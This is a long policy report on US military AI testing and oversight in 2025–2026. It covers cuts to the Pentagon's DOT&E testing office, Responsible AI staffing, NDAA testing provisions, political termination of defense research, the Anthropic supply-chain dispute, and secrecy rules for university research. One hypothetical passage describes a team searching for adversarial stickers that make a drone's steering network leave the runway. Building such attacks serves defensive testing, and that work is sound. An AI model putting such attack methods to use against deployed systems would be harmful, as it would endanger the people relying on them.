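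The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government, manages much of DOT&E's test data. When work on the institute's contract suddenly stopped, DOT&E had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can review classified programs.

GAO's most important finding for AI may concern the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the usual steps in developing and fielding new equipment. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid some operational tests. The route appeals to AI developers because their products can become outdated within months.

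GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault DOT&E would otherwise have caught. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, and a weaker testing office would be less likely to record one. The evidence so far shows lost capacity and greater risk, but not the harm that critics predicted.

### The argument for cutting

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work at DOT&E that slowed the delivery of weapons. The argument has some merit, because the services already run their own tests and DOT&E adds another layer of review. Troops can also die if delays leave them without working equipment. Hegseth acknowledged this trade-off in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

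That trade-off works only if the new equipment performs roughly as expected. If an AI system fails in ways its buyers have not discovered, fielding it sooner reduces the Pentagon's risk of delay but increases the risk to the people using it. Some duplication is also deliberate, because a second reviewer has to repeat part of the first reviewer's work to check it.

The memo promised to save $300 million a year, equal to 86 percent of DOT&E's $349 million account for fiscal year 2025. Congress provided $336 million for 2026, 4 percent less than in 2025. For 2027, the Department of War requested $112 million, a cut of two thirds from 2026 but still $64 million short of the promised saving. So far, appropriators have cut DOT&E's budget much less than Hegseth cut its staff.

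Critics also questioned the motive for the cuts. Several anonymous sources familiar with the decision told Albon that senior leaders were frustrated when DOT&E put the Golden Dome missile defense program on its oversight list, and described longstanding friction between the office and the military services. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and accused Hegseth of politically motivated interference. The anonymous accounts don't prove that Golden Dome was the reason, but losing half its posts soon after a disagreement gives the office a strong incentive to avoid another.

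In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, appropriators gave DOT&E 60 days to report how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, although in June it was analyzing its staffing and workload. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the office also removed all of its public reports from its website, and two Democrats on the Armed Services Committees, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation in August.

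Congress did limit layoffs at DOT&E once. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025. In November, a stopgap spending law that was not specific to testing paused layoffs across the government.

### More money for test equipment, and far more for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon wants to spend less on its independent test office but much more on testing technology. The table gives Department of War figures in millions of dollars, including reconciliation money.

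| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's account | 349 | 336 | 112 |
| Test & Evaluation Science & Technology | 305 | 1,674 | 3,834 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | none | 226 | 54,600 |

The Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the Pentagon's test ranges, runs the Test & Evaluation Science & Technology program. The program develops instruments and methods for testing new kinds of weapons, including hypersonic missiles, lasers and autonomous vehicles. Its budget line has no separate amount for AI, so the twelvefold increase since 2025 is not evidence of a similar increase in AI assurance. Reconciliation provided $713 million of the 2026 total, but the whole 2027 request is in the regular budget.

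Some of this money could still help AI testers a great deal. A better simulator, for example, would let them run thousands of virtual flights in a night, the only practical way to approach the 15,000 runs needed for the taxiing aircraft. But the center is in the same part of the Pentagon as DARPA and the AI office, under an official responsible for developing technology. Better testing tools don't replace an outsider who can insist on hard tests and report failures to Congress.

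Only a little of DOT&E's work appears to have moved elsewhere in the budget. Outside DOT&E's account, the 2027 request has a new $9 million line for live fire testing, which checks how well weapons work against real targets and how well vehicles survive real hits. That would offset only 4 percent of the $224 million cut. A larger program for building test facilities would grow by $346 million, but nothing in the line-by-line budget indicates that it would take over DOT&E's duties.

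The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is responsible for drones and other autonomous weapons, would grow much faster than either testing budget. In 2026 it was smaller than DOT&E's. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, almost 500 times the DOT&E request and about 16 percent of all the money requested for research and testing. Independent testers' work could therefore grow quickly while their budget shrinks. The ratio does not measure how thoroughly the weapons would be tested, because much of the money would pay for hardware and the group could do some testing of its own.

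Most of this growth is unlikely to happen as planned. The Pentagon put $53.6 billion of the group's request, or 98 percent, in the reconciliation package that Congress has not taken up. The remaining $1 billion would still be more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

Congress could also provide more money through the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requested reconciliation money into that budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Multiyear munitions contracts and Golden Dome appear to account for about $50 billion of this, which would leave less than $20 billion for everything else. Autonomous weapons could therefore get a large increase, but not the full request.

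### Responsible AI under new leaders

DOT&E's testers usually see a system late in its development. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, was supposed to help developers find problems earlier. It did this partly through "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

The Pentagon's responsible AI policy held up well through its first change of party in the White House. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under Trump, and Biden's deputy defense secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021. In 2022 the department turned them into a plan with 64 tasks, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was to write the guidance, and the services and defense agencies were to carry out most of the plan.

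CDAO then reported directly to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as a sign that the department gave the office's work higher priority. In August 2025, the office began reporting to the research and engineering chief instead, and some analysts feared that AI would get less attention. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the change had let the office move much more quickly.

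In February 2026, CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). We don't know how many it had filled a year earlier, so we can't tell how much of the shortage was new. In any case, three people would have had little time for each of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by then.

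The program's coordinating council also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI. Staff in four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The lapse began before Trump returned to office, so it is weak evidence of a political decision. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define how the council should work and to deal with the staff shortage.

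GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that in four cases, no requirement for the system matched the Responsible AI principles. In three, officials were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. We can't infer from ten selected cases how common these gaps are, but if nobody continuously monitors a system, it could get worse after an update without anyone noticing.

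Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed what it covered. The strategy called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and set new deadlines for developing AI. According to GAO, it specified that Responsible AI should use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and it made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. These aims have little to do with reliability, since a model with no restrictions on its use can still make errors such as misreading a wet runway.

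The program therefore continued under the second Trump administration, but on different terms. CDAO described its approach as adopting commercial AI quickly and taking "calculated risks". CDAO can still pay for good tests, because a commander who distrusts an AI system may not use it. But CDAO will find it harder than DOT&E would to report that a system is not ready, because its main job is to get AI into use.

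### What Congress has required

Congress has added several duties to test military AI since these cuts, mostly through the yearly defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found that many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require standards and policies for governing AI. The act also created the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials whose tasks include developing policy on evaluating AI.

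The most direct testing requirement is in section 1533, which sets up a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and then brief Congress. Because these duties are in law, a new defense secretary cannot simply drop them as "non-statutory". But CDAO leads the team, so the office responsible for spreading AI will also judge it. The team must also end by 2030, early in the next presidential term, when whoever is in power will have to decide whether to replace it.

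Congress has also looked for ways to make testing faster. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new military equipment. For AI, a faster route could improve testing if it meant small, repeated tests after each update, but it would weaken testing if it mainly let programs avoid a realistic test before troops depend on the systems.

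For fiscal year 2027, a House subcommittee drafted rules that would address the difficulties of testing AI more directly. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force. The new policies would have to cover testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" (checking a system again quickly after it changes). They would apply even to an AI model that only recommends targets, however little it cost.

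Another section would create a program for reporting and fixing AI failures, including those that appear only after a system enters service. The draft would let the Test Resource Management Center set up regional test hubs and require it to keep a list of test facilities, including ones at universities and companies. A separate section would require a process for quickly approving and deploying new AI models. If the Pentagon built that process before the revalidation rules were ready, models could change faster than anyone could test them.

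These sections do not settle who should judge the results. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programs, and consider whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing. An explicit duty would protect AI work from the next search for functions not required by statute, but the office would still need enough qualified people to do the work.

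The Senate failed to take up its version of the 2027 act. POGO, a watchdog group, then reported in September that the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text from the House's bill and the Senate committee's. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and the new Democratic majorities will have to start again.

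## How far can political leaders redirect or end defense research?

Most defense research programs lack even the legal protection that DOT&E has. Presidents, defense secretaries, agency directors and Congress have redirected or ended some of them, occasionally within weeks. They have mostly targeted social science, open-ended university research and projects that caused a public scandal. They have usually spared engineering research on making military systems reliable, but not always the teams doing it.

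| Case | Who acted | Power used | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield Amendment, 1969 | Congress | Condition in the authorization act | Immediate, then relaxed after a year | Few projects ended, and some moved to NSF |
| Information Awareness Office, 2003 | Congress | Ban on spending | 10 months after the first outcry | The office closed, but intelligence agencies took over some of its work |
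| University computer science at DARPA, 2001–2004 | DARPA's director | Choice of programs and performers | About three years | University funding fell by 43 percent |
| Minerva, 2025 | Defense secretary | Ending grants | Seven weeks after the inauguration | The Pentagon ended 91 studies |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Defense secretary | Supply chain security law | 10 days from demand to removal order | The case is still in court |

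### When Congress objects

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, a Democrat, argued that the Pentagon was paying for science that civilian agencies should support. That year's defense authorization act included his amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". A study of why neural networks fail might not have passed that test unless it focused on a military use such as targeting.

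Pentagon officials reviewed their projects and found a military justification for most of them. A year later Congress softened the rule, requiring only that a project have, in the defense secretary's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function. NSF took over some of what the Pentagon gave up, including a dozen university materials laboratories that DARPA transferred in 1972.

The Mansfield Amendment's indirect effect was probably larger. Program managers expected to have to justify each project by its military use, and in the mid-1970s DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, pressed AI laboratories to show what the armed services would get for the money. Tight budgets and disappointing results in AI added to this pressure, so it is hard to say how much of it the amendment caused.

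Congress acted more bluntly in 2003. DARPA had set up an Information Awareness Office the year before under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser whose Iran-Contra convictions an appeals court had overturned. The office's main project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to search travel, financial and other records for patterns that might reveal terrorist plots. Columnists and civil liberties groups attacked it in November 2002, and early in 2003 Congress restricted its use on Americans. In July two senators revealed that the office was also planning an online market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations. Poindexter resigned, and in September Congress banned further spending on the project and closed the office, even though the president's party controlled both chambers.

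Much of the research continued elsewhere. Congress let DARPA keep several of the office's programs, including work on wargaming and translation, and allowed intelligence agencies to use some of the tools against foreign targets. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that core parts of the project had moved, under new names, to a research office at the National Security Agency. That office was a forerunner of IARPA. According to Harris, the project's research on privacy safeguards did not continue after the move.

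This is a worrying precedent for assurance. Congress acted because it feared the government would misuse the tools, yet the tools survived in secret while the research on controlling them stopped. An agency that takes over a controversial project wants its capabilities, and may see less need for the safeguards once the public is no longer watching.

### When a director changes priorities

DARPA turned away from university computer science without a new law or a scandal. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001 under President George W. Bush, wanted results the military could use sooner. Programs had "go/no-go" reviews, often every 12 to 18 months, at which DARPA could drop a team that missed its target. DARPA also classified more of the work after September 11, which excluded many professors and foreign students.

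In April 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that DARPA's spending on computer science had risen 7 percent, from $546 million in fiscal year 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the part that went to universities had fallen from $214 million to $123 million. The universities' share dropped from 39 percent to 21 percent.

Tether told the House Science Committee the following month that these figures exaggerated the change. He said DARPA was paying for more projects that combined several disciplines, which its accounts did not label as computer science. The agency also blamed the decline on the closure of the Information Awareness Office, which had funded university researchers. Both points are reasonable, but they explain only part of the decline. Regina Dugan, who became director under President Obama in 2009, told Congress that DARPA's funding of research universities had fallen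 by half between 2001 and 2008, after adjusting for inflation. One of her aims was to repair the agency's relationship with universities.

Short milestones suit some assurance research better than others. A team can show within a year that its monitor catches more of the images that cause an aircraft's steering network to err. Explaining why the network fails on those images may take much longer, and the team might have nothing to demonstrate after 12 months. DARPA's later decision to fund GARD as basic research for four years suggests that a shift to short milestones can be reversed, though too late to help laboratories that have already closed.

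### The grant terminations of 2025

Defense Secretary Robert Gates started the Minerva Research Initiative in 2008 to pay universities to study the social causes of conflict. It continued under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. In March 2025, less than seven weeks after Trump's second inauguration, the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its social science research and ended 91 studies, including Minerva's, on subjects such as migration and the effects of climate change. That month, DARPA opened SABER, its program on the security of battlefield AI.

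The Pentagon expected to save a little over $30 million in the first year, about 0.02 percent of its budget for research and testing, so cost was probably not the main reason. Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap". Military social science has been vulnerable under Democrats too. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled Project Camelot, an Army study of the causes of revolutions, soon after it caused a scandal in Chile.

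Later in March 2025 Hegseth announced more cuts, including about $360 million in grants. One of these grants was $9 million for a university project on "equitable" AI. Hegseth said he needed "lethal machine learning models, not equitable machine learning models", but the two aims overlap. If a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians makes more mistakes about people with dark skin, it is both unfair and unreliable, and a competent tester would look for the problem for either reason. In 2025, a researcher who called this work fairness research was probably more at risk of losing the award than one who called it robustness research.

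NSF ended far more awards than the Pentagon. Starting in April 2025, it terminated more than 1,600 grants, worth over $1 billion in total, because they did not match its new priorities. It singled out work on diversity and misinformation, and it cut its science education programs especially heavily. By these figures, NSF ended about three times as much as the Pentagon did, even though universities spend more research money from the Pentagon each year than from NSF.

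That comparison is rough. NSF's total is the full value of the grants, including money researchers had already spent. The Pentagon did not publish a complete list of its terminations or explain how it calculated their value, so outsiders cannot count them reliably. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a typical Pentagon award was safer than a typical NSF award in 2025.

The legal powers were similar. Federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, and the government has long been able to end Pentagon contracts "for convenience", even if the contractor did nothing wrong. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to add a similar clause to new grants and to have political appointees review them. That month the Supreme Court also made it harder for researchers to get a terminated grant back. It held, five to four, that claims for the money probably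 belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award payment but usually can't order an agency to resume a project.

In May 2025, less than two weeks apart, NSF and the Pentagon also announced caps on overhead, the money that universities receive for buildings, administration and shared equipment. Both caps were 15 percent of a project's direct costs. A university that normally charges 55 percent receives $1.55 million for a monitoring project with $1 million in direct costs. Under the cap it would receive $1.15 million and have to find the other $400,000 elsewhere or do without. Federal judges blocked both caps in June. The issue is still open, since *FY2026 Department of Defense*, a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, notes that a new overhead model proposed by university associations may be considered for fiscal year 2027.

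Some awards ended for reasons unrelated to their subject. In April 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard in a dispute over antisemitism, admissions and how the university was run, and it later began to cancel them. According to court filings, a DARPA official warned that Harvard had the best-performing team in a program on biological threats and that losing its work would harm national security. The Pentagon ended the $12 million project anyway. In September a federal judge ruled that the freeze and cancellations were unlawful, and the government appealed.

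Cornell received more than 75 stop-work orders from the Pentagon that April and recovered its funding after settling with the administration in November. These cases are more alarming for assurance researchers than Minerva's because the Pentagon wanted the research. Even a program manager who considers a team the best in the field may not be able to protect it from a dispute between its university and the White House.

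### Staff cuts above IARPA

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by nearly half by the beginning of October. She planned to close or merge several centers, including one that tracked foreign influence campaigns. The reorganization needed no new appropriation.

IARPA survived and was opening new programs by spring 2026. It does not publish its staffing, so outsiders can't tell how many program managers it lost or whether those who remain have more work. None of its newer AI programs is clearly about assurance, but it is impossible to say whether Gabbard's cuts, the intelligence agencies' needs or IARPA's own judgment caused this.

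### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

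Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. The company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

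The designation restricts what other contractors can use in their work for the Pentagon, so it went further than the ordinary step of ending a contract with a supplier that rejects the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth made it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of the laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

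On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Since 2018 that court has reversed three major panel rulings that had favored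 the executive branch.

Both sides' arguments were partly about reliability. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that Anthropic's restrictions could make the system unreliable, and the court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. That concern is reasonable, since a military needs to know that its equipment will work, but it doesn't settle whether the model is safe for the use that the restriction forbids.

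Assurance researchers encounter the same disagreement on a smaller scale. A monitor that can stop a taxiing aircraft is also a restriction, and it will sometimes raise false alarms. An engineer might accept those alarms to avoid accidents, while a commander under fire might consider the monitor more dangerous than the fault. Researchers can measure the rates of false alarms and missed faults, but the customer normally decides how to trade them off.

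The risk to a researcher who disagrees with the Pentagon depends largely on what the disagreement is about. The Pentagon pays assurance researchers to report when a system fails a test, and there is no sign that it has used a supply chain law against anyone for doing so. A researcher who tries to control how the military uses the results is in a situation much closer to Anthropic's. The same may be true of a researcher who publicly opposes a weapon that the Pentagon has already decided to buy.

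The Pentagon could punish such a researcher without using a supply chain law. It could end the contract for convenience or leave the team out of the next program, and it would rarely have to explain why. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits and still had no final decision more than eight months after the designation. A university laboratory that depends on one DARPA contract would probably have laid off its staff by then, so the most realistic protection is another source of funding.

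The dispute could also affect research directly. Contractors carry out DARPA's research, so those studying language models may have to leave Claude out of their experiments. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious university might stop using them even where the law didn't require it.

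### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the White House gave the heads of defense and intelligence research a larger part in AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, is a vice chair, so the task force includes the officials who oversee IARPA and DARPA.

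The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

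This could help assurance research. A record of real failures would show researchers which weaknesses matter outside the laboratory. If the science advisers find that nobody knows how to keep advanced models under control, Clayton and Michael are in a good position to ask for money to find out. The task force has also created some demand for assurance in the private sector. On December 3 it agreed with company leaders on deadlines for parts of a voluntary accord they had signed in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

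So far, though, the task force has brought attention and no announced research funding. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the companies could ignore the deadlines without breaking a law. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued more optimistically in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the industry works with the government and others.

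The arrangement also ties assurance more closely to one president. DARPA and IARPA have been politically resilient partly because few people outside their fields pay attention to them. The task force answers to the White House and is much more visible. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance among its members. If the task force chose research topics, the next administration might see those topics as its predecessor's and drop them. The president could also dissolve the task force at any time.

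Its independence is also doubtful. Anthropic, one of the companies that set dates for new safety measures, is still in court against the department where Michael serves. An AI company deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure to Michael's system will know how that dispute has gone. On balance, the task force probably makes new assurance funding more likely during Trump's term but less resilient afterward, unless Congress puts it in the regular budget.

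### Which research has been safe?

The research safest from political interference has been engineering with an obvious military use, done by companies or by universities on good terms with the administration. HACMS, Assured Autonomy and GARD all fit that description, and no president or secretary seems to have tried to end them. Classified work has also been hard to end, as with Total Information Awareness, although the public can't check whether the safeguards on such work survive.

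Social science has been the least safe kind of defense research under both parties. Work on bias, climate and misinformation has been unsafe under Trump, and a future administration could object to different subjects. University research without a near-term use is at moderate risk. Leaders seldom cancel it outright, but they made it harder to justify under the Mansfield Amendment and again under Tether.

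The subject of research has sometimes mattered more than whether the agency funding it is military. The president's 2027 budget request would cut $993 million from NIST, a civilian agency, partly because the administration accuses it of funding a "radical climate agenda". But the same request maintains AI research at key agencies, including civilian ones, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget*. Under this administration, funding for AI research at a civilian agency may be more secure than a Pentagon grant for sociology.

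But leaders can support AI without supporting assurance. In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and replaced "trusted AI and autonomy" with "applied artificial intelligence". Renaming an area doesn't end any program, and CLARA's call for proposals came out after the change. Still, program managers use such lists to justify their budgets, and those who want to study whether an AI system can be trusted now have to argue that the research will help the military use it.

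## Who can take the money, and who can read the results?

A university team with DARPA money can usually publish its results and hire students from most countries, as long as it works with public data and experimental systems. If it starts testing equipment that the military uses, it can lose both freedoms, even if its methods stay the same.

### From open to secret

The basic rule comes from President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), issued when officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Agencies are to leave such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needs to control the results for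 national security must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before making the award. The directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study that found open science was only a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

The protection has two gaps. The directive's last words allow restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called that phrase a loophole. The protection also covers only fundamental research, and the agency decides what counts. DARPA's June 2026 office-wide call lets teams say whether they think their work is fundamental but gives the government "sole discretion" to decide.

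The table shows roughly what each level of restriction means for a university team.

| Level | What the team may publish | Whom it may employ | Who may check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | Everything | People of any nationality, with security checks on senior staff | Anyone |
| Review before publication | What the agency approves | Usually anyone, unless the contract has other limits | Anyone, but only for approved results |
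| Controlled unclassified information | Versions without the protected details | People who need the information for a government purpose | People with the same need and approved computers |
| Export control | Nothing controlled, unless the government approves | U.S. citizens, permanent residents and some refugees; others may need a license | The same people |
| Classification | What the government clears for release | People with security clearances, almost always U.S. citizens | Cleared people who need to know |

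The levels can overlap. For example, a technical drawing of a military drone may be both controlled unclassified information and subject to export control.

When an agency reviews papers before publication, a doctoral student can't be sure of being allowed to publish a thesis chapter, even if the agency approves most papers. A project that accepts the agency's right to block publication can also lose its exemption from export rules, so one contract clause can move a team from the first level in the table to the fourth.

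A law or government policy requires people to protect controlled unclassified information, even though it is not secret. Anyone who puts it in a DARPA proposal has to use computers that meet the 110 requirements in the second level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity standard. A large defense company will already have such computers, but a professor with five students may have to buy them or find a partner.

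Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a professor explains a controlled design to a foreign student, the government treats the conversation as an export to the student's country.

### How one project could change levels

Suppose six doctoral students, four of them on temporary visas, study how to defend a camera-guided taxiing aircraft against deliberate attack. They use a public flight simulator and an experimental neural network like TaxiNet. They write software that searches for stickers that make the network steer the wrong way when placed on the pavement, then train the network to ignore them. DARPA agrees that the research is fundamental. The students publish their code, and a group at another university finds that the defense fails on wet pavement.

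DARPA then asks the team to try the method on a drone that the Air Force already flies. The new contract requires the team to get approval before publishing. The camera's specifications and the steering software are export-controlled, so the team moves the project to separate computers. The four students on visas leave the project because they cannot get licenses in time. The two remaining students find a sticker that sends the drone off the runway in seven of 10 trials. The Air Force classifies the pattern and the success rate because an enemy could print the sticker, and the two students need clearances to continue.

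The team might still get permission to publish an improved search method and its simulator results. But readers would not learn that the method had worked on a real aircraft, the fact a civilian aircraft manufacturer would most want to know. And the group that found the problem with wet pavement could not check whether the drone's new defense has the same fault.

SABER, which tests battlefield AI, can't avoid this problem by excluding military systems, as GARD did.

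### Foreign researchers

Losing four students out of six would not be unusual, since people on temporary visas earn more than half of the computer science doctorates at American universities. For fundamental research, though, the Pentagon's limits depend mainly on a researcher's connections, not nationality. Under rules it issued in March, the Department of War (2026) may not fund a university to do fundamental research with an organization on any of 13 government lists, or with equipment from one. The list that matters most to universities has about 130 institutions, most of them in China. Key researchers also can't take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", such as one in which a foreign government pays them to pass on unpublished American research.

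Weaker connections, such as a professor's recent paper with someone at a listed university, do not by themselves rule out an award, but the Pentagon expects the professor's university to reduce the risk. An assistant secretary can also waive the ban on working with a listed university for an individual grant.

These rules have become stricter under both parties. According to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026), the department issued the first version of the matrix in June 2023, under Biden, has updated it every year since, and made more extensive changes this year than before. Congress added restrictions in the defense authorization acts for 2025 and 2026. But it left out the SAFE Research Act, a House proposal to deny federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign organizations. AIP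 reported that the American Physical Society and university groups had opposed the proposal.

The Pentagon has also begun to enforce the rules more aggressively. On August 17, 2026, it announced that it had told about 30 universities to audit their ties to listed institutions and report by the end of the month. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026) explains that a university that does not comply could lose its eligibility for future federal research money. A researcher with no foreign connections could therefore lose funding because of a colleague in another department.

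Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews* warned that the Pentagon's requirements are separate from export control, so a university whose research is exempt from export control may still have to meet them. Civilian agencies may not be much easier for foreign researchers. FAS's *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) noted that Democrats on the House science committee were worried about possible new limits on foreign researchers at NIST, the civilian agency that ran TrojAI's tests.

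### Universities that refuse secret work

Many universities do not allow classified research on campus. They usually argue that a university exists to share knowledge, and that most of the faculty could not judge a secret thesis. Stanford, for example, generally refuses projects that must be secret or that exclude people by citizenship.

The bans tend to move secret work elsewhere. MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus, and Johns Hopkins does much of its own at APL, one of TrojAI's testers. Stanford cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, after student protests against military research. The institute, now SRI International, was one of TrojAI's lead contractors. Professors and students on campus can then work openly, but most of them never see how their methods perform on military equipment.

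Congress may want more universities to do restricted work. The 2026 defense authorization act directs the Pentagon to assess programs that would support secure research facilities and networks at universities, according to Duke University's *NDAA Text Released, Vote Expected Wednesday*. Such programs could help a small assurance group that can't afford secure computers, but the assessment doesn't commit the Pentagon to creating them.

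### Will AI researchers take military money?

Some researchers who could work for the Pentagon don't want to. In 2018 Google employees protested their company's role in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The protest gave the impression that the whole technology industry was hostile to military work.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) found less hostility than that when they surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their title, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, quotes two respondents' reasons for and against taking Pentagon money. FedScoop reported that 38 percent saw working with the military positively, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent saw it negatively. Only 7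 percent felt extremely negative about working on the Pentagon's AI projects, according to CSET.

These figures are rough. Fewer than one in 10 of the several thousand people who were sent the survey answered it. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the people who answered may not have been typical. The survey covered company employees, but universities do much of the assurance research that DARPA funds.

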